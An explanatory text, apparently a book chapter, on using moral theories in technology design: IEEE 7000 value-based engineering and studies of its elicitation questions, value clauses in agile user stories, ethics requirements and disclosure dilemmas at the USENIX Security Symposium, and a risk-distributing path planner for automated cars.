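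In the telemedicine case, the questions turned up 253 possible good effects on values and 214 bad ones. The company's original business plan had mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Grouping the 467 effects into 14 clusters took several days. Each cluster has a core value at its centre, surrounded by the more specific things people had said about it.

One of the core values was equality. The chief executive wanted every patient to have the access to good specialists that richer people often keep for themselves. Poor and uninsured people should be able to use the service, and the recommended specialists had to be willing to treat the patients it sent. There was also a risk that the service might shut out people who had no computer or were nervous of using one, and that doctors on video calls might take less care with uninsured patients.

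The company can act on the last of these points in its software by keeping a patient's insurance status off the doctor's screen. Winkler takes a second example, an airport body scanner, from the standard itself. The table shows both examples.

| Stage | Telemedicine service | Airport scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | Equality | Privacy |
| What it means here | Uninsured patients get the same care | Nobody sees the shape of a passenger's body |
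| Ethical value requirement | Nothing biases doctors against uninsured patients | The system protects images of passengers' bodies |
| System requirement | The doctor's screen doesn't show insurance status | The screen marks suspicious objects on a generic outline of a body |

An ethical value requirement links what people care about to what engineers build. It should be specific enough to check, so Spiekermann and Winkler recommend giving each one a minimum threshold. This works the same way as writing duties as testable requirements, except that the team starts from anything people value, not only from what it owes them. Winkler points out that even the scanner's system requirement is too vague to build, since a programmer also needs to know how much metal counts as suspicious.

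Stakeholders rarely list everything that matters about a value, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy. Patients talked about controlling their health data, keeping it secure and staying anonymous. European data-protection law adds points that none of them raised, such as being able to take the data elsewhere.

Many of the requirements do not involve code. Spiekermann and Winkler list five examples for equality, and all five are jobs for the company's managers. A database of specialists does not improve equality if none of the specialists will treat poor patients at an affordable price.

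The team asks what could go wrong with each technical requirement, then designs a control against each threat. For instance, insurance status might still reach the doctor through a billing code on a referral form, so the form would need changing too. When health, security or a legal duty is at stake, the team also estimates how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do, and records any remaining risk. All of this goes into the Value Register, which numbers each step so that someone can trace a field's absence from the doctor's screen back to the value of equality years later.

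### Ranking values without weighing them

The company couldn't put all 14 core values first. Under the standard, executives and stakeholder representatives rank them using seven criteria:

- Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
- The organisation doesn't use people merely as a means.
- Its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking under their own maxims.
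- The ranking respects the organisation's own ethical principles, if it has any.
- The organisation can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
- The environment suffers as little as possible.
- The organisation has considered existing ethical guidelines.

The second and third come from Kant. The last brings in laws and human rights agreements. Spiekermann and Winkler use these to move privacy back up the ranking in the fashion shop, where customers had placed it below help.

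Several of the criteria help more with deciding whether to build the system than with ranking the values within it. Winkler also doubts that people will agree on the first criterion. Some will think a map service that reveals where people are is good for society because it helps catch criminals, and others will think it plainly harmful.

If the seven criteria don't settle the order, teams can turn to the German philosopher Max Scheler, who thought values have a natural ranking. In his view, a value is higher if it lasts longer, gives deeper satisfaction and doesn't need another value to justify it. In the telemedicine case, doctors' respect for each other ranks above efficiency, because efficiency needs another value to justify it. Among the standard's own examples, fairness ranks above convenience.

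Ranking values avoids the need for a common unit for privacy and time, but it ignores amounts. Privacy presumably ranks above convenience, so the health-diary team would strip the diary text from its crash reports, even if users lost a hundred times as many hours as a result. A ranking also can't show how small a loss of fairness has to be before a large gain in convenience makes up for it. Spiekermann and Winkler don't think values should be traded against each other at all, and a strict deontologist might sympathise. Most teams will have to make some trade-offs anyway, because they have limited time.

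Winkler has a more practical worry, that the "value lead", the specialist who guides a team through the process, has too much power for one role. This person identifies and analyses the values, brokers compromises between stakeholders and writes up the result. The managers responsible for a project must also approve what stakeholders read about it, so they could hold back an embarrassing finding.

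### What 71 students came up with

The elicitation step uses the three moral theories as prompts. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023, *The Power of Ethics*) tested whether these prompts work better than ordinary planning by having 71 master's students in information systems plan a product twice.

In the first semester, 12 students worked on an app that organises bicycle couriers and 24 on a smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine. The researchers invented both products but modelled them on those of real companies. A year later, 35 more students, nearly all in pairs, worked on a real telemedicine platform, which its chief executive presented to them. The platform almost certainly belonged to the start-up described above, so the two accounts aren't independent. Each pair handed in one analysis, so there were 54 analyses in all.

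The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning. They then drew up a product roadmap (a plan of the features a company wants to add over time) based on new technology, competitors and what users need. After six hours of lectures on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology, they answered the questions about consequences, character and maxims, in that order, for the same product. They labelled each answer with the value involved and proposed a feature to deal with it.

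Two coders sorted more than 2,000 ideas into categories. If a student had an idea twice, only the first occurrence counted.

| Average per analysis | Roadmap | Ethics task (new ideas only) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.02 |
| Groups of stakeholders | 2.33 | 4.94 |
| Ideas about values | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Kinds of value covered | 2.09 | 4.30 |

None of the 54 roadmaps mentioned a possible harm. When answering the ethics questions, students noted that couriers might feel exhausted and powerless, and that a child who always played with a digital toy might become less creative. Technical values, such as IT security or ease of use, made up 62% of the value ideas on the roadmaps but fewer than 5% in the ethics task. About half of the ideas in the ethics task concerned individual people, for example their free time or their control over their own lives.

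In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), Bednar and Spiekermann had already used the same students' answers to compare the three theories with each other. In the table, an intrinsic value, such as health, is good in itself, and an instrumental value, such as efficiency, is good because it leads to something else.

| Question | Ideas about values, with repeats | New ideas per analysis | Different values named | Share of ideas about intrinsic values |
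|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences (utilitarian) | 583 | 9.33 | 78 | 46.7% |
| Character (virtue) | 386 | 5.94 | 79 | 21.0% |
| Maxims (duty) | 295 | 2.50 | 74 | 56.9% |

The question about consequences produced the most ideas, many of them about values already in the news, such as privacy and health. It also produced more ideas about intrinsic values than the duty question, roughly 270 against 170, although they made up a smaller share of its total.

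The character question was the only good source of ideas about virtues and vices, and it produced 44 of the 47 virtues that students named. In answering it, students asked whether people would become less patient once they could always reach a doctor, and whether a child would be less brave without the bear.

The question about maxims produced the highest share of intrinsic values, such as freedom and equality, but students had already written down more than half of the 295 ideas it prompted. Only about 135 were new, or 2.50 per analysis. Privacy was the most common repeat. Bednar and Spiekermann worry that students were naming whatever principles are currently popular, which isn't what Kant intended.

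The environment accounted for only 1.1% of the value ideas in the ethics task and none on the roadmaps. Bednar and Spiekermann suggest students could have raised issues such as the waste from toys full of electronics. They don't know whether the theories or their own instructions explain the lack of environmental ideas. Either is possible, because all three questions direct students towards people. A team that works this way may have nothing to rank under the environmental criterion.

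### What the comparison can show

The most striking result, zero harms on the roadmaps against ten in the ethics task, is also the weakest, because only the ethics task asked students to list harms. The roadmap task asked about technology, competitors and customers. Bednar and Spiekermann weren't surprised to see fewer harms on the roadmaps, but they hadn't expected zero. They argue that the comparison is still fair because companies plan this way. In a survey they cite, 89% of product managers listed maintaining the roadmap among their activities.

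That is a reasonable defence of the roadmap as a starting point, but companies don't rely on roadmaps to find harms. Many have lawyers, security staff and support teams who look for them in other ways. Citing an earlier version of the study, Spiekermann and Winkler write that the method detects ten times more harm than ordinary development. The data don't support this, because a multiple can't be calculated from a baseline of zero and the students weren't doing ordinary development.

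Every student also did the roadmap first. By the time they reached the ethics task, they had spent weeks with the product and received six more hours of teaching, so they would probably have had new ideas whatever the second task was. A control group that drew up two roadmaps would have shown how many new ideas to expect without the ethics task. Bednar and Spiekermann admit that they didn't randomise the order and ask readers to treat their statistical tests with caution. They did leave several weeks between the tasks and drop repeated ideas.

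Any idea that came up in both tasks counted only toward the roadmap, which makes the count of new ideas stricter for the ethics task. Dropping repeats removed about 300 of the 1,264 value ideas from the ethics questions, some because they had been on a roadmap and others because an earlier ethics question had already produced them. This makes the gap between 5.4 and 17.8 more impressive.

The same rule also distorts the originality scores, which Bednar and Spiekermann set higher when fewer other students working on the product had the same idea. The ethics task scored 0.60 and the roadmap 0.30. But the obvious ideas that came up in both tasks counted only towards the roadmap, so the ideas left for the ethics task were bound to be rarer. The duty question came last and had the highest score of the three, 0.69, probably for the same reason.

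The order of the questions matters less for how the three theories rank by number of ideas. Bednar and Spiekermann had run two small pilot studies beforehand. In one, the duty question came second and still produced the fewest ideas. In the other, separate groups answered separate questions, and the question about consequences again produced the most ideas, followed by character and then duty.

The participants were students, working for course credit and facing an exam on both tasks. Bednar and Spiekermann point out that the students had taken more than 2,000 hours of classes in management and IT, and that the telemedicine case was real, but accept that practitioners know their customers and industry better. In a company, people also have to defend their ideas to colleagues with a budget, which would probably shorten the list of harms and might improve the quality of those that remain.

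Finally, Bednar and Spiekermann counted ideas without judging them, so a list of ten harms could contain ten serious problems or ten far-fetched ones. They say that every value idea is potentially relevant later in the process, and that there were too many for people to rate one by one, but they could have rated a sample. Because nobody built any of the three products, the study also can't show whether couriers or patients would have been better off.

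It also tests only part of what the theories are for. Nobody in the ethics task multiplied likelihoods by numbers of people, or stated the maxim behind a design and asked whether everyone could act on it. The third question asks about maxims that team members already hold, which is much easier. So the experiment suggests that moral theories help people think of more things, but it doesn't show whether they help people choose.

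A fairer test would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign half the students to the three questions and give the other half the same amount of time with one plain instruction, such as "list everyone this could hurt, and how". If both groups found about the same number of harms, a team could skip the philosophy at this stage. The plain instruction would probably work well for finding harms, but it seems unlikely to produce many ideas about a child's courage.

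### Use by a start-up and by UNICEF

Spiekermann and Winkler report that the analysis at the telemedicine start-up suggested that ranking doctors by their colleagues' opinions could breed envy, competition and distrust. They recommended that the company become a platform where doctors help each other with difficult diagnoses, so that a list of trusted specialists would grow out of the cooperation. The chief executive preferred the mission based on equality, which needed less infrastructure, and didn't want to hear that distrust among doctors could ruin the business.

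The company spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which refused to cooperate. The chief executive then dropped the ranking.

The product changed in the direction the analysis had pointed, but only after the associations refused. The case is some evidence that the questions can find commercially important problems, but it is weaker than it looks because at least one of the 214 possible bad effects on the list was likely to come true. Spiekermann and Winkler blame the timing, since the briefing came a year into the project, when the business idea was already fixed. They advise companies to start earlier, or to wait until they are in such deep ethical trouble that they'll accept radical change.

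The other published use is at UNICEF, which applied the method to Yoma, a digital platform for young people. The platform's chief technology officer told Spiekermann that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would "definitely use it again". This is encouraging, but it is one manager's opinion, given in an interview with the method's main author. His estimate is about how people design, and Spiekermann and Winkler don't list any features that changed.

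They acknowledge that applying the method to an existing system often means changing its architecture. Companies also need partners who will open their systems to inspection, and most suppliers of online services won't. A start-up with a budget for five people can do little about the security of another company's video software, so it may have to leave its suppliers out of the ethical analysis or give up the product.

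### The comparison nobody has made

Case studies like these can't show what would have happened without the method. According to Winkler, the convincing test would be to develop the same software in parallel with different methods and compare the effects of the finished products. When he wrote in 2023, nobody had done this. He thinks it would cost too much, and that differences in the teams' skill and motivation would be almost impossible to rule out.

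As a cheaper substitute, he proposed judging the requirements before anyone builds the product. By his measure, a good requirement is original and feasible, and it benefits individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the long-term upkeep of the software.

To test this, he asked 293 people, most of them students, to imagine that only one navigation app was on the market and to write down what its makers should never forget. Five groups got different instructions. One wrote about goals, one about needs and one about user requirements. The other two wrote about values, one with a general definition and one with a definition based on Scheler, like the one in IEEE 7000. Two coders turned the answers into 89 requirements, such as showing the arrival time, and 162 other people rated them.

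The wording made little difference. People given Scheler's definition wrote fewer requirements about what the app should do, an average of 2.23 against 3.44 for those who wrote about goals. The general definition of values led to slightly more original requirements about qualities such as reliability than the user-requirements version (0.96 against 0.95). Neither definition improved ratings for effects on people, society or the environment, and requirements from the general definition scored slightly worse on the economy, 5.61 against 5.75 out of seven.

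Winkler calls the results inconclusive. He takes them as a sign that replacing the word "goals" with "values" isn't enough to make software more ethical, and that teams also need the moral questions. The first point seems right, but his experiment can't support the second because nobody in it answered the moral questions. His participants spent about five minutes on the task, while Bednar and Spiekermann's students had six hours of lectures on moral theory, so neither study is much evidence for or against the other's findings.

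His substitute also has a limit, because a better list of requirements doesn't guarantee a better app. Teams drop requirements, misunderstand them and run out of time. We would learn more from a trial that followed a few dozen small teams to a finished prototype than from another count of ideas, even if the teams weren't perfectly matched.

### Fitting the standard into agile work

Agile teams work in short rounds and rarely want the five processes and register of IEEE 7000. Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer say in *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering* that busy engineers can easily ignore existing codes and guidelines because they have to look them up. Their method, Ethical Software Engineering, puts ethical questions into documents that agile teams already write.

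The main one is the user story, a short description of a feature in a fixed form: as a certain kind of user, I want to do something, so that I get some benefit. Zimmermann and colleagues add two clauses, one naming the values the feature promotes and another, beginning "accepting that", naming the values it reduces. A story for a courier app might read, "As a dispatcher, I want to see where every courier is, so that I can reassign late orders, and that punctuality is promoted, accepting that couriers' privacy is reduced."

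This takes a minute to write and puts the drawback for the couriers in the same sentence as the feature. The programmer who builds the feature will also see it, though they may never open a Value Register. A team could then ask whether the dispatcher needs to see couriers who are on a break.

Zimmermann and colleagues call writing these clauses Story Valuation. They add one other new practice, an Ethical Review, and adjust several existing ones, such as the checklist that tells a team when a feature is finished. They also match the processes in IEEE 7000 with agile practices, based on the literature and their own experience. The match is loose in places because agile teams have no direct equivalent of the standard's process for sharing information with stakeholders, and they do much of their design work as they go, without writing down the risks.

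Some of their questions raise issues that Bednar and Spiekermann's students missed. One asks which resources the system will consume and whether its benefits justify that. A team answering it about a smart teddy bear would probably consider the batteries.

They also built a prototype tool that searches a project's code and documents for signs that a feature might harm a value. The tool was technically feasible but raised ethical concerns of its own, and they want more research before deciding how to develop it.

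The weak point of the story template is the word "accepting", which lets a team write down a harm and carry on. Someone who believes couriers have a right not to be watched on their breaks would want a way to refuse the story, but the template has none. A team could add its own rule, such as requiring a representative of the people affected to see any story that reduces a value on an agreed list before it goes ahead.

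## Ethics analysis in computer security research

Companies can choose whether to follow IEEE 7000, but every paper submitted to the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025 and 2026 needed a written discussion of its ethics. The symposium, organised by the computing association USENIX, is one of the four leading conferences in computer security. Researchers in this field look for weaknesses in systems, usually other people's, and publish what they find.

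### Whom to tell about a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A researcher who finds one can tell the maker, a government agency, the public or nobody, and each choice can hurt people. If researchers publish at once, attackers learn about the flaw before the maker can fix it. If they keep quiet, an attacker may find it while users remain unprotected.

Researchers who find a vulnerability usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing once there has been time for a fix. Many still use the older name, "responsible disclosure", which presupposes one view of responsible behavior.

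Reporting a flaw to the maker before publishing doesn't always work. A flaw may affect so many companies that somebody has to coordinate them all, and the researchers may not be able to find out who maintains the faulty code. The maker may also sue. A lawsuit kept one paper out of the 2013 USENIX conference and delayed its publication until 2015.

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents seven scenarios about disclosing a security flaw. In the first, researchers clearly should tell the company before the public. In the second, the company doesn't care about security and would go to court to block publication, so telling it first leaves users worse off than publishing immediately would. In a later one, the company would fix the flaw immediately but also sue, and a PhD student couldn't graduate until the case ended. In the last, most of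 the company's users are sharing explicit pictures of people without their consent, and an attacker could use the flaw to expose the users' names.

### The implant whose maker went bankrupt

Kohno and colleagues modelled their main scenarios on the trolley problem, in which someone must either let a runaway trolley kill five people or divert it so that it kills one. The fullest version of their best-known scenario is in a magazine article by Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), *Computer Security Research, Moral Dilemmas, and Ethical Frameworks*.

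A company makes a wireless medical implant that extends patients' lives by ten years on average. No other device does the same job. The company goes bankrupt when about 85,000 people in the United States have the implant, and doctors keep implanting the leftover stock. Researchers then discover a software flaw that could seriously harm patients if anyone exploited it. Nobody can fix it, because the company no longer exists.

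Three further assumptions make the case simpler than real life. Nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public. Other engineers would learn nothing from hearing about it. The researchers can't tell only the doctors, because the news would leak, so they must tell everyone or no one.

The two analyses look at different rows of the same table:

| | Tell nobody | Tell everyone |
|---|---|---|
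| Patients who keep the implant | Ten extra years | Ten extra years, some of them in fear |
| Patients who remove or refuse it | None because of the flaw | They lose up to ten years |
| Attacks | None | None |
| Patients' right to decide about their own bodies | Violated | Respected |

A consequence analysis uses the first three rows. Telling everyone brings no benefit, because there are no attacks to avoid, no fix to install and no lessons to learn. It does cause harm. If one in a thousand of the American patients had the implant removed, those 85 people would together lose up to 850 years of life. On this analysis, the researchers should tell nobody. Kohno and colleagues reach the same conclusion whether they count health, happiness or satisfied preferences, since they assume that most patients would rather not have known.

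The duty analysis starts from the last row. The researchers owe patients the chance to make an informed decision, the same chance drug companies give when they mention side effects in television advertisements. If the researchers keep quiet, new patients will agree to surgery without knowing about the flaw, and existing patients can't reconsider. So the researchers should tell everyone, even though most patients would have preferred not to know.

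One could object that informed consent covers only relevant facts, and that a flaw nobody will ever exploit is irrelevant because it poses no risk, just as an advertisement doesn't list side effects that never happen. But some patients would decide differently if they knew about the flaw, so it is relevant to them. The disagreement is over whether the patient or the researcher decides what is relevant. A duty-based thinker will probably say the patient, although that is hard to accept when it leads someone to give up ten years of life over a danger that doesn't exist.

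The consequence analysis doesn't depend on the risk of attack being zero. If a patient would live 20 more years without the implant and 30 with it, and an attack would kill at once, removing the implant would increase the patient's life expectancy only if the chance of an attack were above one in three. A small risk matters more to the duty analysis, because if publishing the flaw led to attacks that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the researchers would also have to consider the victims' rights.

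In an informal poll, readers split over what the researchers should do. In practice, the researchers would have more options. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, could make the decision and work with doctors on a message that wouldn't frighten people. Kohno and colleagues also suggest that makers could deposit their source code with a third party, so that someone could fix an implant if its maker went bankrupt.

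### A reviewer who learns too much

In another dilemma, an employee of a software company sits on a conference's program committee, the group that decides which papers to accept. One confidential submission describes a serious flaw in the company's product that will take a long time to fix, and the authors haven't told the company yet. The employee promised to keep submissions secret, and the company's leaders agreed to that condition.

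A consequence analysis favors telling the company. The researchers would lose control over the timing and might find their paper harder to publish, but millions of users would get protection sooner.

A duty analysis favors silence because the employee promised to keep the paper confidential. The employee's maxim would be something like "when a confidential paper contains something my employer needs, I will pass it on". If every reviewer did that, researchers would stop submitting such papers, and reviewers would have no secrets to pass on. The maxim defeats itself in the same way as a false promise to repay a loan.

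The conflict between utilitarian and duty-based analysis depends partly on the type of utilitarianism used. Kohno and colleagues apply act utilitarianism, judging this one leak by its own consequences. A rule utilitarian would consider what happens if reviewers leak routinely, and would probably conclude that researchers would submit fewer flaws for review and users would be less safe, which is also a reason for the reviewer to stay silent.

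The employee could ask the committee's chairs for help, and the chairs could ask the authors to tell the company immediately. But authors may not feel free to refuse people who are about to judge their paper. It also seems unfair for a company to get early warning because one of its staff is on the committee. Conferences can avoid most of these problems by having authors contact the affected company before they submit, which USENIX later came to expect.

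### What the dilemmas are for

Kohno and colleagues don't say which choice is right in either case or recommend one theory over the other. They think both have serious limits and point out that both come from Western philosophy. They claim that the theories help people argue better. The two security researchers among them had often seen program committees split over whether a paper was ethical, with some members thinking about harms, others about rights, and nobody noticing the difference. Naming the difference at least lets members see what they disagree about.

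They also warn against choosing an outcome and then looking for a theory to support it. They want researchers to think about ethics before starting a project and to accept that some projects should not be done.

For real projects they propose a procedure called ethics modelling. It borrows from threat modelling, in which security engineers list what an attacker might target:

1. List everyone the decision could affect.
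2. For each of them, list what they could lose or gain, such as health, money or privacy.
3. For each possible decision, write down the benefits and harms to each person, and the rights it supports or violates.
4. Do this once assuming that no attacker appears, and again assuming that one does.

They then want authors to publish their reasoning under both theories, especially when the two disagree. The fourth step is the useful addition for software teams in general. The health-diary team's crash reports look harmless, but they could do harm if somebody broke into the server.

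The scenarios can't show how often the theories conflict in practice, because Kohno and colleagues chose ones with two options and a clear disagreement. They wrote dozens of realistic scenarios and set many aside, some because both theories gave the same answer and others because neither gave a clear one. They tested the wording in seminars and classes and found that the scenarios prompted good discussions, but they didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions afterwards.

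### From the Menlo Report to a compulsory page

Security researchers started to argue about ethics in earnest around 2009, over whether they could infiltrate botnets, the networks of infected computers that criminals control. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for research on information and communication technology. Its authors took three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1970s American statement on research with human subjects, and added a fourth:

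- **Respect for persons:** get informed consent and protect vulnerable people.
- **Beneficence:** weigh the risks against the benefits and keep the harm small.
- **Justice:** share the burdens and benefits fairly.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** comply with the law and be open about the work.

The Menlo Report also extended the principles beyond study participants to anyone whom the research could affect through data or live systems. This matters in security because an experiment on a server can harm users who don't know about the research.

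For a decade the Menlo Report had little visible effect on the conferences. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, read 99 of the calls for papers that the four conferences had issued since 1998. USENIX's calls first mentioned ethics in 2013, in one sentence, and no call mentioned the report until 2022.

A scandal sped up the adoption of ethics review at security conferences. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, code changes that contained deliberate vulnerabilities, to see whether the developers would accept them. The researchers hadn't asked for consent, and their university's institutional review board, which checks research on people, decided that the study didn't involve human subjects. A leading conference accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after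 an outcry. The next year, USENIX and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy set up research ethics committees to examine papers that reviewers had flagged.

USENIX made an ethics discussion compulsory for 2025. In that year's guidelines, it distinguished tangible harms, such as losing money, from violations of rights that may cause no tangible harm, such as studying data that people expected to stay private. It linked weighing harms against benefits to consequentialism and the Menlo principle of beneficence, and it linked protecting individuals' rights to deontology and respect for persons. It referred authors to the paper by Kohno and colleagues for an introduction to consequentialism and deontology.

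When utilitarian and duty-based analyses agree, authors can report both, and readers will have more confidence in the study. When they disagree, authors should explain how and why they chose their course of action. USENIX doesn't say how to choose, so authors need a rule of their own, such as treating duties as limits on the pursuit of good outcomes.

### What authors had to write

The 2025 guidelines were a suggested starting point, and authors could use another method. For 2026, USENIX made a stakeholder-based ethics analysis the default, and authors who preferred another approach had to justify it. The analysis went into an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations", directly after the main text. It had four parts:

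1. **Stakeholders.** Everyone the research could affect, including companies, society at large and the research team, and how both the work itself and its publication could affect them.
2. **Impacts.** The principles that the authors considered, the tangible harms, and any violations of rights.
3. **Mitigations.** What the authors did to reduce the harms, and which harms remained.
4. **Decision.** Why they went ahead with the research, and separately why they decided to publish.

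Authors also had to confirm that they had read the guidelines, that they believed the research and their plans for it were ethical, and that the appendix followed the rules. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, incomplete, or had the wrong title.

Suppose researchers found that ten health-diary apps send diary text in their crash reports. The stakeholders would include the users, the relatives they write about, the developers and the researchers. Publishing could show criminals which servers to attack, and reading real reports to prove the leak would violate users' privacy. The researchers could reduce both harms by testing with invented diaries and telling the developers before publishing. Some risk would remain because a developer might never fix the app. The researchers might still publish, because users can't protect themselves from a leak they don't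 know about.

Neither approval from a review board nor an earlier paper's use of the same method, both common defences, was enough to justify a study. USENIX doesn't expect review boards to understand security research, and circumstances and knowledge change over time.

The rules on disclosure were stricter. Authors had to tell whoever was responsible for a vulnerability as soon as they found it, unless they had strong reasons to wait that concerned the interests of users or the public. They also had to name the people they had told and describe the outcome.

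USENIX has since dropped this requirement. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 conference describes an ethics appendix as "no longer mandatory" but "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject one on ethical grounds. USENIX expects most papers to use established methods and need little analysis, and wants to reserve serious effort for new or substantial risks.

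### Ethics in 1,154 papers

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) gives the best picture of the field when a discussion of ethics was still optional. It covers all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024. Three people coded the papers, but after the first 460, only one person coded each paper, with a spot check of a tenth of the total.

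They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers, or 73%. Another 270 had a section on it and 45 discussed it elsewhere in the text. Only 36 named the Menlo Report, although 251 discussed something that fits one of its principles:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Telling someone about a vulnerability | 257 |
| Balancing or reducing risks | 159 |
| Confidentiality | 110 |
| Informed consent | 89 |
| Compliance with laws | 56 |
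| Fairness and equity | 18 |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 11 |

Papers about human subjects account for much of this. Of the 116 that involved people, 102 discussed ethics. Of the other 1,038, only 213 did, or about one in five. Many of those were proofs or new system designs, whose authors may have thought ethics didn't apply to their work. The researchers who ran the Linux study also believed they weren't experimenting on people.

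Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers, in interviews that averaged 48 minutes. Most described ethics as a balance of harm and benefit, usually without calling this consequentialism. One thought that refusing to cause a small harm could be unethical when the research would do much more good. Another would never run a study without people's consent. Many relied on instinct or on what their PhD supervisors had taught them, and few had formal training in ethics.

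The interviews also revealed decisions that don't appear in the papers. Several researchers had dropped ideas because they couldn't find an ethical way to test them. One had changed a network-scanning study in case the scans crashed old equipment. So counting ethics sections underestimates how much researchers think about ethics, at least among those willing to be interviewed about it.

Kohno, a co-author, also held a chairing role on USENIX's ethics committee for 2025 and 2026. As with IEEE 7000, some of the evidence comes from people who helped to shape the rules. Here the counts aren't flattering to the field, which makes them easier to believe.

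### Better studies or more text

The compulsory ethics section changed what authors submitted. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX rejected over 20% of first-round submissions for 2025, mainly because they had no ethics section. The conference's chairs report that 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions failed to meet the submission rules, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. If the 245 were over 20% of the first round, the 105 were under 10% of the second. Authors had learned to include the section, but this doesn't show that they had thought harder about their research.

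Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 people between April 2025 and January 2026. Ten were senior, mostly former conference chairs, and ten were junior, mostly PhD students. More than half said writing an ethics section helped them reflect. One interviewee had given ethics more thought for the 2025 USENIX conference than for any previous submission, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for later papers.

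Two junior researchers, however, had copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the ethics section. A former chair said that almost everyone they had spoken to hated the requirement, mainly because of the automatic rejections. Another senior researcher compared it to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords. Six people thought that some work, such as cryptography, doesn't need a long ethics discussion.

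Twenty volunteers can't show how common each reaction is, and people who care about ethics were probably more likely to agree to an interview. But if even some of them admit to copying, the practice can't be very rare among everyone else.

The timing of ethics sections is a bigger weakness than copying. Authors usually write the section after finishing the study, and the ethics committee sees the paper only after that. A good section can't undo the harm to patients if a scan has already crashed a hospital's machines. Two senior interviewees recalled an ethics advice service for authors that closed because hardly anyone used it. One explanation was that the people who most need advice don't realise that their work raises an ethical question.

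Interviewees were more enthusiastic about help than about rules. On a scale of one to five, they gave an average of 4.60 both to guidance for particular research methods and to adding outside ethics experts to the committees. A badge for papers with outstanding ethics sections averaged 2.45. Interviewees were told to ignore practical limits, so the high scores are probably generous. USENIX tried adding ethics experts in 2025 by pairing philosophers with technical reviewers, and two interviewees thought it worked well.

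Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the ethics section compulsory, with clear exceptions. Authors would answer the four questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and could then certify that their work needs no further discussion. USENIX had already made the section optional for 2027 when their paper appeared in August 2026. Their proposal looks like the better compromise, because if the section is optional, it will mostly be written by authors who already know their work raises ethical questions.

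The USENIX disclosure rule is more likely than the appendix to have changed what researchers do. They have to contact the maker of the vulnerable product, and reviewers can ask what the maker replied, so a paragraph from a language model can't satisfy the rule. But disclosure was already common, with 257 papers mentioning it in 2024, and nobody has measured whether the rule made it more frequent or earlier.

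The change for 2027 gives researchers a chance to test whether requiring an ethics section affects how studies are done. The section was voluntary at USENIX in 2024, compulsory in 2025 and 2026, and is now voluntary again, while the other three conferences never required one of every paper. Researchers could compare all four over those years on decisions made before the writing starts, such as how long authors waited to tell a vendor about a flaw, or how often they scaled down an experiment on a live system. If those numbers rose at USENIX in 2025 and 2026 but not elsewhere, the rule probably changed some studies.

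## Systems and interfaces analysed with moral theories

An automated car has to choose its path repeatedly as traffic moves, so engineers who want it to follow a moral principle must write that principle into the software beforehand, whereas a security researcher can spend weeks on a single decision about whether to publish a flaw. Software that allocates a limited budget raises the same problem as the car, and researchers have turned moral theories into formulas for both. For manipulative interfaces, they have applied several theories to the same cases by hand and compared the conclusions.

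### From crash dilemmas to everyday risk

The best-known study of ethics and automated cars is the Moral Machine, an online survey whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Millions of people saw a car about to crash and chose which of two groups it should kill. They mostly spared people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was much weaker in some parts of the world.

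A year earlier, an ethics commission appointed by the German government had published rules that forbid some of these choices. When an accident is unavoidable, the software may not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition, and it may not offset one victim against another. The commission thought programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general could be acceptable. The rules therefore put duty first and give outcomes a limited role. The Moral Machine measures what people prefer, and even a widespread preference for hitting older people rather than younger ones doesn't establish that the choice is right.

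Neither helps much with writing the steering software, because cars rarely face a choice between two certain deaths. They face many smaller choices about speed and distance, each of which makes somebody slightly safer and somebody else slightly less safe. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore wrote a path planner that distributes risk. It works in four steps:

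1. Generate many possible paths for the next few seconds, and estimate the risk that each path brings to every road user.
2. Sort the paths into four levels of validity. A path that puts someone above a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
3. Calculate a cost for each path in the highest level that has any.
4. Drive the cheapest path, then start again.

Risk is expected harm, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm is scored from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h hits a cyclist doing 18 km/h in the same direction, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 30 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash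 records to convert such changes into a chance of serious injury, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. They left out age and sex, as the German rules require.

### The cost of a path

The risk part of the cost is a weighted sum:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

- J_B is total risk, averaged over all road users. This is the utilitarian term.
- J_E is inequality, the average difference in risk between any two road users.
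- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on this path, however unlikely. It represents priority for the worst-off, and Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to Rawls.
- J_R is responsibility. It reduces the weight of risks to people who brought them about, for example by breaking traffic rules.

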